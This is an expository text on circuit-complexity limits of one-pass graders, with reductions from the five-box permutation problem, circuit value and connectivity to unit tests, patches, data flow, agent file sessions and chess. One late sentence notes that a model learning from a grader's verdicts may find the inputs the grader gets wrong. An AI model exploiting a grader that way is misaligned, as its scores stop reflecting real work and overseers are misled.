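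Once a program can jump to any line, following it is L-complete, even if it has no variables. The proof uses the directed line from the previous section, whose links are given in scrambled order. Each link, such as 17 → 4, becomes a program line, "17: go to 4". To decide which of two vertices u and v comes first, the reduction replaces u's line with one that prints "yes" and halts, and v's line with one that prints "no" and halts. Execution starts at the vertex with no incoming link, and the program prints "yes" exactly when u comes before v.

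*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves a related result for two scrambled chains of equal length, where the task is to find the end of the chain that contains a given point. That proof assumes TC0 ≠ NC1, while the result for the program with jumps requires only the weaker assumption TC0 ≠ L.

The problem stays in L when programs have counters, provided the number of counters is fixed and their values stay below a fixed power of n. The line number and all the values then fit into O(log n) bits, so a machine with logarithmic memory can run the program directly. *Cons-free Programs and Complexity Classes between LOGSPACE and PTIME* (Jones, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2020) describes L in these terms, as the class of problems that *cursor programs* decide, which have a fixed number of pointers into a read-only input.

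Limited memory bounds the length of any run that halts. A program with 200 lines and three variables from 0 to 999 has 200 × 1,000³, or 200 billion, configurations. If a run visits one of them twice, it repeats forever, so any run that halts does so within 200 billion steps. Doubling works here too, because a table of where each configuration leads after one step can be used to build a table for two steps, then four, and so on. After 38 rounds, the table covers every run that halts. But it has 200 billion rows, so a model with enough layers for 38 rounds would still be far too narrow to use this method.

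An array that the program can overwrite breaks the limit on memory. Recursion does too, because the computer must remember every unfinished call, though this is easier to overlook. Jones and colleagues show that cursor programs with recursive functions decide exactly the problems in P, although each variable still holds only a pointer. These programs may take exponentially many steps. Those that halt in polynomially many steps need only O(log² n) bits of memory, with guessing, so they probably cannot decide every problem in P. Simple recursion adds no computing power. For example, a list has even length if the list without its first item does not. A method that Greibach published in 1975 turns this kind of definition into a loop with a fixed number of pointers, though in this example the running time rises from linear to quadratic.

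The range of the variables matters as much as their number. Starting from x = 2, running x := x · x thirty times produces a number with more than a billion bits. Taking the remainder modulo an n-digit number after each step keeps x short, but doesn't obviously make the result easy to predict. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists this task among those that researchers conjecture require many sequential steps.

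### One assignment per gate

Following a program is P-complete when the program has polynomial memory and runs for polynomially many steps. The proof uses the *circuit value problem*, which is to find the output of a Boolean circuit's last gate, given the circuit and its input bits.

To turn a circuit into a program, give each gate its own variable and write one assignment for it, after the assignments of the gates it reads. Jones and colleagues give an example with four gates, where x₀ is the constant 0 and x₁ is the constant 1:

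| Gate | Assignment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ := x₁ ∨ x₀ | 1 |
| 2 | x₃ := x₂ ∧ x₀ | 0 |
| 3 | x₄ := x₃ ∨ x₂ | 1 |
| 4 | x₅ := x₄ ∨ x₃ | 1 |

The program ends with x₅ = 1, the output of the circuit. A constant-depth circuit can do this translation because each gate can be translated separately. The program has no loops, jumps or conditions, and sets each variable only once. Even so, a one-pass grader that could check the claimed result of every such program could also evaluate every circuit.

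It remains to show that every problem in P reduces to circuit value. Each cell of a Turing machine's tape depends only on its immediate surroundings one step earlier, a fact already used in the argument for trace-supplied checks. A small circuit of fixed size can therefore compute the cell's new contents. Kabanets (2017), in *CMPT 407*, arranges copies of this circuit in a grid, with one row for each time step and one column for each tape cell. A run of t steps needs at most 2t cells, so the grid has about 2t² copies, or two million for 1,000 steps. The last row shows whether the machine accepts. Because the grid is regular, an AC0 circuit can write out its description.

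The example contains no NOT gates, and circuit value remains P-complete without them, because a circuit can compute the opposite of every value alongside the value itself. For instance, the opposite of y ∧ z is the OR of the opposites of y and z. Computing the opposites at most doubles the number of gates.

### Why reusing results makes the problem harder

Evaluating a formula is only NC1-complete. A circuit differs from a formula in that, as Dawar, in *Complexity Theory*, puts it, identical subexpressions need not be repeated. Written as a formula, the example becomes

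$$\big(((x_1 \vee x_0) \wedge x_0) \vee (x_1 \vee x_0)\big) \vee \big((x_1 \vee x_0) \wedge x_0\big).$$

It has seven operators instead of four, and the expression for x₂ appears three times. If the program continued with each gate reading the previous two, the formula for x₅₀ would contain that expression about 7.8 billion times. Rewriting a circuit as a formula therefore doesn't work as a reduction, because the formula can be exponentially longer.

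How hard a program is to follow depends on how many earlier results must stay available for later use, not on the length of the formula. In the continued example, each line needs only the last two results, so two one-bit variables would be enough and the problem is in NC1.

A formula uses each intermediate result only once. At each operator, one can first evaluate the operand that needs more storage, keep its value, and then evaluate the other. Evaluating a formula with up to a million constants this way never takes more than 20 stored values. *On the complexity of computing Strahler numbers* (2025) studies the Strahler number, a measure of this storage. Deciding whether an expression's Strahler number is at least a given k is NC1-complete if the expression is given as ordinary text, and L-complete if it is given as pointers from each operator to its operands. A list of assignments resembles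 the pointer form, because each variable name refers to another line.

In a circuit, thousands of results may be needed again much later. Paul, Tarjan and Celoni proved that for some circuits with n gates, a method that stores the values of single gates and recomputes discarded ones must hold about n/log n values at once, or roughly 50,000 for a million gates. Jones and colleagues give a recursive program for circuit value that stores no results, so it evaluates x₂ three times in the example, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of gates.

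The game for evaluating formulas fails for the same reason. When a formula is cut at one of its subformulas, only one bit passes between the two pieces, but cutting a circuit in half may leave thousands of bits passing between the halves, and the players would have to name them all.

None of this proves that circuit value needs a lot of memory, because a method does not have to store the values of gates one by one. In *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, Shalunov (2025) builds on work by Williams to show how to evaluate a circuit with s gates in about √s bits of memory, up to logarithmic factors. For a million gates, √s is 1,000, far below 50,000 but far above log₂ s, which is about 20. A method that needed only O(log s) bits would prove L = P.

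### Step limits in unary and in binary

*Bounded simulation* is the problem of deciding whether a machine M accepts an input x within t steps, given M, x and t. M can also be a program in an ordinary programming language. The difficulty depends on how t is written in the submission.

In unary, t is a row of t ones, so a limit of a million steps takes up a million symbols. The submission is therefore at least as long as the run, so simulating the run step by step takes polynomial time. The problem is P-complete, and the reduction is simple. For any problem in P, the reduction writes down the description of a machine that solves it, the input, and as many ones as the machine may need steps.

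In binary, the same limit takes only 20 bits, and each further bit doubles it, so 40 bits allow about a trillion steps. A submission of length n can therefore describe a run of about 2^n steps, and the problem is complete for EXP.

One-pass graders provably cannot solve this version, whatever the relation between TC0 and NC1, because TC0 is contained in P and the problem is not in P. Hadzilacos (2025), in *A decidable language that is not in P*, shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether M accepts x within 2^|x| steps, where |x| is the length of x. If such an algorithm existed, one could build a machine D that reads the description of a machine M, uses the algorithm to find out whether M accepts its own description within the limit, and does the opposite. D would run in polynomial time, so one could add unused instructions until its description was long enough for D to finish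 within the limit when reading it. D would then accept its own description exactly when it does not accept it, a contradiction.

Limiting memory instead of steps also gives an unconditional result. A short program with 40 one-bit variables can use them as a binary counter and run for a trillion steps. Predicting the result of such programs, with any number of variables and no step limit, is PSPACE-complete. By the space hierarchy theorem, polynomial memory solves problems that logarithmic memory (L) cannot. TC0 lies within L, so one-pass graders cannot predict the results of these programs in general either.

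Both proofs use runs that are exponentially longer than the submission. A run completed on a real computer is much shorter, but it can still be far longer than the program's text, since a ten-line loop may take a billion steps. The description of a grading job should therefore include a step limit and how that limit grows with the length of the submission.

### One run and all runs

Checking whether code passes a test involves only a single run, because the test fixes the input. Deciding whether the code is correct is a different task, even when the code has no loops, because the answer must hold for every possible input.

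If two programs each read 30 bits, and one returns the AND of the bits while the other always returns 0, they disagree on only one of about a billion inputs. A thousand random tests would have about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the difference.

Deciding whether two loop-free programs agree on every input is complete for *coNP*, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has short evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. (NP is defined in the same way for "yes" answers.) If two programs differ, the evidence is an input on which they return different results. Kabanets uses the P-completeness of circuit value to prove that deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1 is NP-complete. Completeness for coNP follows by turning the circuit into a program with one assignment per gate and comparing it with a program that always returns 0. The two programs agree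 on every input exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1. Every problem in P is also in coNP, so a one-pass grader that always judged equivalence correctly would imply TC0 = P, among other things.

Many practical cases are easier than this suggests. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that current tools often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems. In October 2026 the worst case also turned out to be less costly than most researchers had assumed, at least for formulas that are an AND of short clauses, each an OR of at most k variables or their negations. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that decides whether some assignment makes such a formula true. For n variables and any fixed k, its running time is a polynomial factor times

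$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, according to which the case k = 3 takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The problem is still NP-complete, but the algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP, because many translations into this form add too many variables. Program equivalence has the same difficulty because the usual translation adds a variable for each gate. Comparing two programs with 30 inputs and 1,000 assignments gives a formula with more than 1,000 variables, whereas trying every input takes about a billion runs.

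If the programs may contain loops, no algorithm can decide whether they always agree. Given a machine M and an input x, let program A read a number t, run M on x for t steps, and return 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Let program B always return 0. Both programs halt on every input, and comparing them on a particular t takes only a bounded simulation. But they agree on every t exactly when M never halts on x, and no algorithm can decide whether a machine halts. The proof is similar to Hadzilacos's, but without the step limit. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't.

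A real computer has finite memory, so whether its programs halt is technically decidable. A machine with n bits of memory that runs for more than 2^n steps must be in a loop. But *Lecture 14*, from a University of Washington course, notes that a modest laptop has hundreds of gigabits of memory, while the universe has only about 2^262 atoms.

Some questions about all inputs are decidable even for machines with unlimited memory. Gajser (2015) studies whether a single-tape Turing machine takes at most Cn + D steps on every input, where n is the input's length. For any fixed whole numbers C ≥ 2 and D ≥ 1, this problem is coNP-complete and therefore decidable.

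Evidence helps a grader less in checking that two programs are equivalent than in checking a single run. To show that two programs differ, a submission can include an input and the traces of both runs, which a grader can check in one pass. Showing that they are equivalent takes a proof about all inputs. If every equivalent pair of loop-free programs had a proof of polynomial length that a polynomial-time algorithm could check, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. For programs with loops, some equivalent pairs have no proof at all in any given sound proof system. Otherwise, an algorithm could decide equivalence for programs that always halt by searching for a proof and a differing input at the same time. A grader can check a proof in one pass, like a trace, as long as it has no gaps.

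## Grading jobs that contain these problems

Few people need a grader to track five boxes or evaluate Boolean formulas. They want to know whether a patch works, or who may open a file. To show that such a job contains one of the hard problems, one writes a reduction in four steps:

1. Choose the hard problem that the job resembles. Rearrangements suggest the five boxes, nested conditions suggest formulas, chains of links suggest connectivity, and results that stay in use suggest circuits.
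2. Replace each symbol of the hard problem with a fixed piece of the job's input, such as a line of code or a sentence.
3. Check that the answers match. The right verdict on the new input must be "yes" exactly when the hard problem's answer is "yes".
4. Check that the replacement is local. Each piece may depend on one symbol, or a few, but not on anything that takes a long computation over the rest.

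If every step works, a grader that is always right about the job also solves the hard problem, because a constant-depth circuit can translate instances of that problem into instances of the job.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. For example, a translation that adds a comment after each line of code giving the current value of every variable has already done the hard part. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the extreme case of an encoding that lists each integer's prime factors, which makes factoring trivial.

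To show that a job is hard, one must reduce the hard problem to the job. A reduction in the other direction does not show this, because easy jobs also reduce to hard problems. For example, one can check whether brackets balance by running a short program and looking at its output. Predicting the output of programs is P-complete, but matching brackets is in TC0. The reduction shows only that someone who could predict the output of every program could also check brackets.

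### From five boxes to a Python assertion

The log from the section on permutations applies (1 2 3 4 5), then (1 3 5 4 2), then the inverse of each. The variables p, q, r, s and t can represent the five places on the shelf, with the boxes as their values. Each permutation becomes one line that reassigns all five variables. The right-hand side lists, for each place in turn, the variable whose box moves there. Since (1 2 3 4 5) moves the box in place 5 to place 1, its right-hand side starts with t.

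```python
p, q, r, s, t = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
p, q, r, s, t = t, p, q, r, s
p, q, r, s, t = q, s, p, t, r
p, q, r, s, t = q, r, s, t, p
p, q, r, s, t = r, p, t, q, s
assert p == 1
```

The variables hold 5 1 2 3 4 after the first rearrangement, then 1 3 5 4 2, then 3 5 4 2 1, and finally 4 3 1 5 2. The assertion fails because p is 4. The grader has to say whether the assertion holds, given only this text.

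The reduction needs only the logs that Barrington's construction makes from formulas, and checking those is already NC1-complete. One assertion is enough for these logs because each either returns every box to its starting place or takes box 1 to place 3, so p ends at 1 exactly when the order is unchanged. It would not be enough for an arbitrary log, since swapping only the boxes in places 2 and 3 changes the order but leaves p at 1. The example comes from the formula x ∧ y with both variables true. If either were false, the assertion would hold.

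The program does not need the values 2 to 5 either. Starting from 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives the same verdict, so the program has only five bits of memory.

Each character in the replacement depends on only one log entry. Only the number of lines has to grow. Every line has 30 characters, including the line break, so a circuit can use a character's position to find its log entry, then look up the character in a table with 120 rows. A one-pass grader that judged every such program correctly would therefore put NC1 inside TC0.

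### Tests and patches

Other jobs need different pieces and different things to grow.

| Grading job | Hard problem inside it | What must grow | One pass fails unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a unit test's result | five boxes | statements executed | TC0 = NC1 |
| The same, when many values stay in use | circuit value | values and statements | TC0 = P |
| Reviewing a patch against tests | as for unit tests | code that the tests run | as for unit tests |
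| Tracing untrusted data | directed connectivity | steps between input and dangerous call | TC0 = NL |
| Finding a dependency cycle | directed connectivity | length of the cycle | TC0 = NL |
| Applying nested access rules | Boolean formulas | depth of nesting | TC0 = NC1 |
| Judging files after an agent's session | five boxes | renames | TC0 = NC1 |
| Judging a chess position from its moves | five boxes | moves, with draws ignored | TC0 = NC1 |
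| Tracking who holds what in a story | five boxes | trades | TC0 = NC1 |

The Python program above is itself a unit test, and a long one would be unusual. But the code under test can be short and never change, as long as the test's input can grow:

```python
def run(gates):
    v = [0, 1]
    for op, i, j in gates:
        v.append(v[i] & v[j] if op == "and" else v[i] | v[j])
    return v[-1]
```

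Each gate of a circuit becomes one entry in the list, such as ("or", 1, 0), and the test asserts that the function returns 1. This is the circuit value problem, so predicting the result is P-complete even if the grader has seen this function many times.

A grader reviewing a patch may have to decide whether the patched code passes its tests. Even a tiny patch can make this hard, because the difficulty depends on how much code the test runs, not on the length of the patch. Suppose a function sets the variables p, q, r, s and t to 0, shuffles their values over many lines and returns p. The patch changes the initial value of p to 1. A test that expects 1 passes exactly when the 1 ends up back in p.

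*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) studies the related question of whether two patches for the same bug pass and fail the same tests. To cover this question, the reduction needs only an added reference patch that returns 1 directly. The two patches then agree on the test exactly when the shuffled value comes back to p.

A reviewer may also want to know whether two patches behave alike on every input, the program equivalence question from the previous section. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) examined this question for 331 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Its method, which predicts how each program would run on chosen inputs, flagged 109 patches as behaving differently from the reference, and execution confirmed 94 of them.

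### Data flow and dependencies

Security reviewers ask whether data from an untrusted source can reach a dangerous operation. On Android, for instance, *FlowCFL* (2020) describes the aim as detecting flow from sources such as location data to sinks such as the internet. The hard problem here is directed connectivity. Each vertex becomes a variable, and each link becomes one assignment that may or may not run. The links 17 → 4, 9 → 17 and 4 → 23 give:

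```python
v4 = v17 = v23 = "0"
v9 = input()
while more():
    if more(): v4 = v17
    if more(): v17 = v9
    if more(): v23 = v4
eval(v23)
```

The reviewer does not know what `more()` returns and must allow for every possibility. The user's input can reach `eval`, which runs it as code, exactly when the links lead from 9 to 23. Here the input takes two rounds of the loop to get there. Because the loop can repeat, the order of the assignments doesn't matter, so the translation can keep the links in their original order.

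Compilers and analysis tools answer more general questions of this kind, and the way they combine information changes the complexity. *On the computational complexity of Data Flow Analysis* (Sood and Krishnan, 2013) compares two standard definitions of the right answer. In the first, the analysis follows every path through the program separately and combines the results at the end. Computing this answer is NL-complete when the set of possible facts is fixed. In the second, the analysis combines facts wherever two paths meet and continues with the result, and the problem becomes P-complete even with four possible facts.

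The proof of P-completeness turns each meeting point into a gate. A fact is a pair of bits, and combining two facts takes the AND of each position. If one path brings (x, 1) and the other brings (1, y), the combined fact is (x, y). The next statement can then turn this into (1, x ∧ y) or (1, x ∨ y). Tracking paths separately never combines x and y. Plain "trusted" and "untrusted" labels that assignments only copy don't interact either, so tracing them is still a connectivity problem. Sood and Krishnan also cite an earlier P-completeness result for analyses limited to paths on which every function returns to its caller.

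A dependency cycle, in which package A requires B, B requires C and C requires A, can stop software from installing. Directed connectivity can't be reduced to finding such a cycle just by turning each link u → v into "u requires v" and adding "t requires s". The added requirement closes a cycle if a path leads from s to t, but the graph may already contain another cycle unrelated to s and t.

The fix is to make n copies of each of the n vertices, numbered 0 to n − 1. The link u → v becomes "u-0 requires v-1", "u-1 requires v-2" and so on. Each vertex copy also requires the next copy of the same vertex, so that short paths can still reach the last copy of t. Every requirement leads from one copy to a higher-numbered one, so they cannot form a cycle. Adding a requirement from t's last copy to s's first creates a cycle exactly when the original graph has a path from s to t. A graph with 10 vertices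 and 20 links gives 9 × (20 + 10) + 1 = 271 requirements, and a circuit can write each of them separately.

Both graph jobs are easy to grade if the submission includes evidence. It can print the cycle or, if there is none, list the packages so that each comes after everything it requires. The tool in *Program Analysis via Multiple Context Free Language Reachability* (2024), which its developers ran on graphs with thousands of vertices, reports the path that untrusted data takes without increasing the complexity of the analysis. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly proves that checking whether a proposed chain of deductions is valid and connects its two ends is in TC0.

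### Access rules and agents' files

Suppose a grader must decide whether a policy allows a request from a staff member who is not a guest. Replacing each 1 with "staff", each 0 with "guest", and the operators with words turns the formula (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) into the policy "(guest and not staff) or (not guest and staff)". The policy allows the request exactly when the formula is true. The policy must be part of the submission, and its nesting must be able to grow.

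The difficulty of the job depends heavily on the form of the rules. In a flat list where the last matching rule wins, the grader only has to find that rule, which is an AC0 task. If groups can contain other groups, deciding whether someone belongs to a group means following links, and the job is NL-complete. If a group can also be defined as the people who are in both of two other groups, group definitions act as OR gates ("in either") and AND gates ("in both"), and the job becomes P-complete.

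Graders also judge the work of AI agents that type commands on a computer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for instance, describes a method in which a language model scores agents' sessions on command-line and coding tasks and picks the best. One thing such a grader may need to know is which file ended up where. Three commands swap two files:

```
mv f1 tmp; mv f3 f1; mv tmp f3
```

Any rearrangement of five files takes at most four swaps, so each permutation becomes a block of 12 commands, padded where necessary with commands that do nothing. If only f1 contains the customer's data at the start, then f1 contains it at the end exactly when the Python assertion holds.

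Most sessions are easier to grade than this. When commands write new contents directly into a file, the last write determines what the file contains. When the transcript shows directory listings and file contents along the way, the job becomes a trace-supplied check. Other sessions leave out information that the grader needs. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* that real code often branches on random numbers, hidden settings or replies from other services. If the transcript doesn't show which branch ran, adding depth to the grader cannot recover it.

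### Chess games and stories

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, reduce the five boxes to chess. The job is to determine the resulting position from a starting position and a list of moves, each written as the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8. White meanwhile moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1, so a swap takes 12 moves in all.

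Rooks and queens can both make these straight moves, so the same 12 moves work whichever of the pieces are on the two squares. Each permutation becomes a fixed series of swaps, and the rook finishes on a8 exactly when the first box returns to its place. As with the assertion on p, the grader only needs to check one square.

Standard chess notation names the piece, as in "Ra7" for a rook that moves to a7, and Merrill and colleagues note that this may make the job easier. In their construction it clearly would, since there is only one rook and the last move marked R shows where it is.

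The reduction also ignores draws. A real game can end because positions repeat or because each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The 75-move limit leaves room for at most 12 swaps. The hardness result therefore applies to tracking pieces through move lists of unlimited length, not to complete games under tournament rules.

In the story version, five people each have a coin, and all the coins are dimes except Carl's. Alice and Carl trade coins, then Bob and Emma trade, and so on. Each permutation becomes at most four sentences about trades, and the grader must check a claim about who ends up with the coin that isn't a dime. The story always has five people, even as the number of trades grows.

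A small change in wording removes the difficulty here too. Merrill and colleagues contrast their story with a well-known test by Kim and Schuster, whose format is not NC1-complete. In that test, a sentence like "move the book into Box 2" names the object, so the last such sentence about the book gives its location. In the Merrill story, "Alice and Carl trade coins" leaves out which coins they hold, so the reader has to know the result of all the earlier trades.

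### The shell game on video

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles the cups. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, prove that following identical objects through a video is NC1-complete for any fixed number of objects, provided there are at least five. Their reduction turns each swap of two neighbours into a short clip. One object moves up, across and down into the other's place, while the other passes below it in the opposite direction. The objects move so little between frames, and stay so far apart, that each can be matched unambiguously from one frame to the next. Longer sequences of swaps need more frames but not a larger picture.

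They also tested models that accept video, on 50 clips with cups and 50 with playing cards. Each clip had three objects and five swaps and lasted about 12 seconds. Guessing gives 33 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the start of the year, scored 34 per cent, and the other models were also close to chance.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 per cent on the cup videos in an older benchmark, but many of these had transparent or distinguishable cups, or no shuffling. It scored 31 per cent on the 65 clips with three identical cups and at least one swap.

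These failures are not evidence for the circuit bound, because constant-depth circuits can track three objects. The models failed because they misperceived the motion. They also did no better than chance with two cups, where one only has to count the swaps, and their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. Some wrote out their reasoning and still failed, because they listed swaps that never happened.

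Liu and Lee then trained Molmo2, a model that can follow objects on screen, to write down the target's coordinates every half second before answering. It reached 91 per cent after training on 300 text-only examples. Writing down the coordinates gives the model more computation and helps it make better use of its visual input. The second benefit probably matters more with three cups.

### When typical submissions are easy

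The reductions produce unusual inputs, such as a thousand lines that shuffle five variables. Typical submissions may be short, their steps may be able to run in any order, or only a few steps may depend on order. If one of these properties is guaranteed, with a fixed limit, the job falls within constant depth. Whether real submissions meet such a limit depends on the job.

The objection holds for chess, because the rules themselves limit the construction. It also holds for ordinary stories, which contain few trades, and for access policies with three or four levels of nesting, which a circuit can evaluate one level at a time. In most sessions, agents write files far more often than they swap them.

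Patches are a mixed case. Ugare and Chandra tested ways of judging, without running any code, whether an AI-written patch agrees with the correct one. Half of the 200 patches were right. Comparing the text of the two patches gave 73 per cent accuracy with the best cut-off. A single call to a language model gave 80 to 87.5 per cent, depending on the model and on whether it saw the changed files. The model could write some reasoning in that call, so this was not a one-pass grader. Accuracy rose to as much as 93 per cent when the model explored the repository and had to trace each test.

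Most of these patches evidently need little tracing. Some of the remaining mistakes came from paths the model had not followed to the end, but one of the main examples requires only a lookup. Two patches to Django, a web framework, seem to format a year identically, but the file defines its own `format` function, which fails when it receives a number. A one-pass grader could find that definition if the file were in its input.

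For unit tests, the best evidence comes from CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with inputs and expected outputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) counts the steps in each run at which a change to a variable could affect the final output. Many runs have very few such steps, as the objection predicts, but another large group has very many. The paper concludes that real code needs more than remembering the last value written to each variable.

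That is a reasonable conclusion, but it doesn't put the second group outside TC0. A running total also depends on every step, and a threshold circuit can compute it. A test is hard in the sense of the five boxes only if the order of its steps matters in a way that counting cannot capture, and the CruxEval analysis does not separate such tests from ones like the running total. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) says only that hard tracking problems could conceivably arise within ordinary text.

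Benchmark functions are also short. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studied a model that writes out the value of every variable after each line it simulates. Its record exceeded 8,000 tokens in only 0.8 per cent of runs on CruxEval and 4.1 per cent on HumanEval, another set of small programming tasks. On CruxEval, strings made up 73 per cent of its wrong answers but only 46 per cent of the outputs. On tests like these, handling text causes more trouble than the length of the run. Tests of production code can loop over far more data, so the objection is weaker for them.

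It is weakest for data flow and dependencies in large projects, where graphs with thousands of vertices are normal. The steps on a route have to come in order, and nothing limits how many there are. A reviewer could look only for routes of at most eight steps, which is an AC0 job, but would miss the longer ones.

The objection fails whenever the person or model that writes the submission gains from fooling the grader. A programmer who wants to hide a data leak can send the data by a long route, and a model that learns from a grader's verdicts may find the inputs the grader gets wrong.

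### Jobs with no known reduction

No reduction is known for judging whether an essay has a pleasant style, a reply is polite, or a search result is relevant to a query. A reduction needs a right answer for every input, including very long and odd ones, and the only standard for these jobs is what people would say. A grader may still do them badly for lack of taste or knowledge, but circuit complexity gives no reason to expect one pass to be too few.

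If checking a fact requires the date a treaty was signed, and the grader did not learn that date in training, a deeper circuit would not supply it. Checking whether a summary is faithful to its source mostly means finding the passage that supports each statement.

A broad grading instruction can include a hard problem. Judging whether an answer is helpful includes judging whether its code works, and grading a summary of the coin story may require checking who ends up with the odd coin. One can split the rubric and apply the four steps to each part. The grader can judge the tone of a code review in one pass even if it cannot reliably judge in the same pass whether the reviewer is right about the test.

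## How firm the assumption TC0 ≠ NC1 is

Almost every limit on one-pass graders described so far has a condition such as "unless TC0 = NC1". Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

On 24 November 2026, Computational Complexity called VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year so far. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone had proved any two of TC0, NC1, L, NL and P equal or distinct earlier that year.

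### What researchers have proved

In the 1980s, researchers proved limits on what small AC0 circuits can compute, and then on AC0 circuits with added gates that count modulo a prime. In 2010, Williams proved that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with gates that count modulo a composite number, such as 6, cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with guessing. Threshold gates are the natural next step, but nobody has proved that any problem in NEXP lacks constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size.

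Grewal and Kumar's *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* describes the largest part of TC0 for which superpolynomial lower bounds are known. This part includes gates that test whether more than k bits are 1, as long as k stays below a small power of n, whereas a majority gate needs k = n/2.

These results allow the circuits for different input lengths to be unrelated. A one-pass grader corresponds to a uniform family, and researchers can prove more about uniform families. Allender's theorem that the permanent is outside uniform TC0 relies on diagonalization, the method behind the machine D that does the opposite of what an algorithm predicts. Such a machine has to construct the circuit whose output it reverses, which it can do only if the family is uniform.

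The conjecture about graders is also the weaker one, because it concerns only uniform circuits. If uniform TC0 equalled uniform NC1, a single uniform TC0 family would track the five boxes, and the two classes would also be equal for nonuniform circuits, where the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated. Separating the classes for nonuniform circuits would therefore prove the conjecture about graders, but a proof for uniform circuits alone would be enough.

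### The natural-proofs barrier

Many circuit bounds rest on a weakness shared by all functions that the circuits can compute. For AC0, the weakness is that fixing most of the input bits in the right way makes the output constant while a fair number of bits remain free. Parity is not in AC0 because it lacks this weakness, since flipping any free bit still changes the output.

Razborov and Rudich observed in 1997 that such proofs establish more than they need to. A program given the full table of a function's values can test for the weakness in time polynomial in the size of the table, and a function chosen at random almost never has the weakness. The proof therefore provides an efficient way to distinguish functions with small circuits from random ones. Razborov and Rudich call such proofs *natural*.

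For threshold circuits, such a test would break cryptography. A *pseudorandom function* has a secret key, and without the key no efficient test can distinguish the function from a random one. Naor and Reingold built candidates for such functions in TC0, whose security rests on standard assumptions such as the hardness of factoring. A natural proof that some function lacks polynomial-size threshold circuits would provide a test that distinguishes these candidates from random functions, no matter which function the proof was about.

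The barrier limits the methods of proof, but it is not evidence that TC0 equals NC1. It does not apply to diagonalization, or to arguments based on a property that random functions lack. The five-box task has such a property, in that a long log can be split into shorter logs of the same kind.

### How small a bound would be enough

That property makes a proof look surprisingly close. Suppose circuits of some constant depth can multiply m permutations of five items using m³ wires (connections between gates). One such circuit for a log of a million entries has 10^18 wires. If the log is cut into blocks of 100, multiplying the entries within each block takes 10,000 small circuits with a million wires each, or 10^10 wires in all. Two more rounds combine the 10,000 results, which adds only about 1 per cent to the total number of wires but triples the depth.

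Using more rounds reduces the number of wires. If the first circuits have m^k wires, r rounds with equal blocks use about n^(1 + (k−1)/r), which is below n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 once the constant r is large enough. So if TC0 equals NC1, the boxes have constant-depth threshold circuits of almost linear size. A proof that the boxes need n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth, for one fixed ε such as 0.01, would therefore separate the classes. Allender and Koucký published this argument in 2010, with evaluating Boolean formulas as an example. Results of this kind, in which a weak lower bound implies a strong one, are called *hardness magnification*.

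Blocks of equal size waste wires, because later rounds have fewer permutations to multiply and can afford larger blocks. If every round may use the same number of wires, the exponents for k = 3 are:

| Rounds | Equal blocks | Growing blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.667 | 1.421 |
| 6 | 1.333 | 1.096 |
| 10 | 1.200 | 1.018 |
| 20 | 1.100 | 1.0003 |

With growing blocks, the excess over 1 shrinks exponentially with depth. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that an even smaller bound is therefore enough. It must show, for every constant c > 1 and all sufficiently large depths d, that some NC1-complete problem needs

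$$n^{1+c^{-d}}$$

wires at depth d.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved a bound of this form for parity in 1997, with c ≈ 2.41. The bound also applies to the boxes, because if a log has the same swap for each 1 and an empty move for each 0, the boxes return to their original order exactly when the number of 1s is even. But at depth 10 it gives only n^1.00015, whereas c = 1.1 would give n^1.39. Parity cannot give the stronger bound needed, because it is in TC0 and has circuits whose size follows the same formula with a smaller c. A proof of the stronger bound therefore has to use a property that makes the boxes harder than parity.

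*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, lists no improvement on 2.41 as of August 2026 and calls the gap the sharpest known between a routine calculation and a major separation. Nearly thirty years without progress suggest that the calculation is not routine. A small exponent also doesn't mean that a proof is near. In some of the results in *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (Atserias and Müller, 2025), the bound that would imply a major theorem is smaller than bounds already proved for other problems.

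The block method reveals one obstacle. If a single gate could compute any function of n^δ entries, constant-depth circuits could multiply the whole log with about n wires. A proof method that gives the same lower bound when such gates are allowed therefore cannot prove a bound of n^(1+ε) wires for the boxes. Grewal and Kumar show that the two main methods for AC0 and its extensions with counting modulo a prime still work when gates can compute arbitrary functions of a small number of inputs.

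### Two layers of threshold gates

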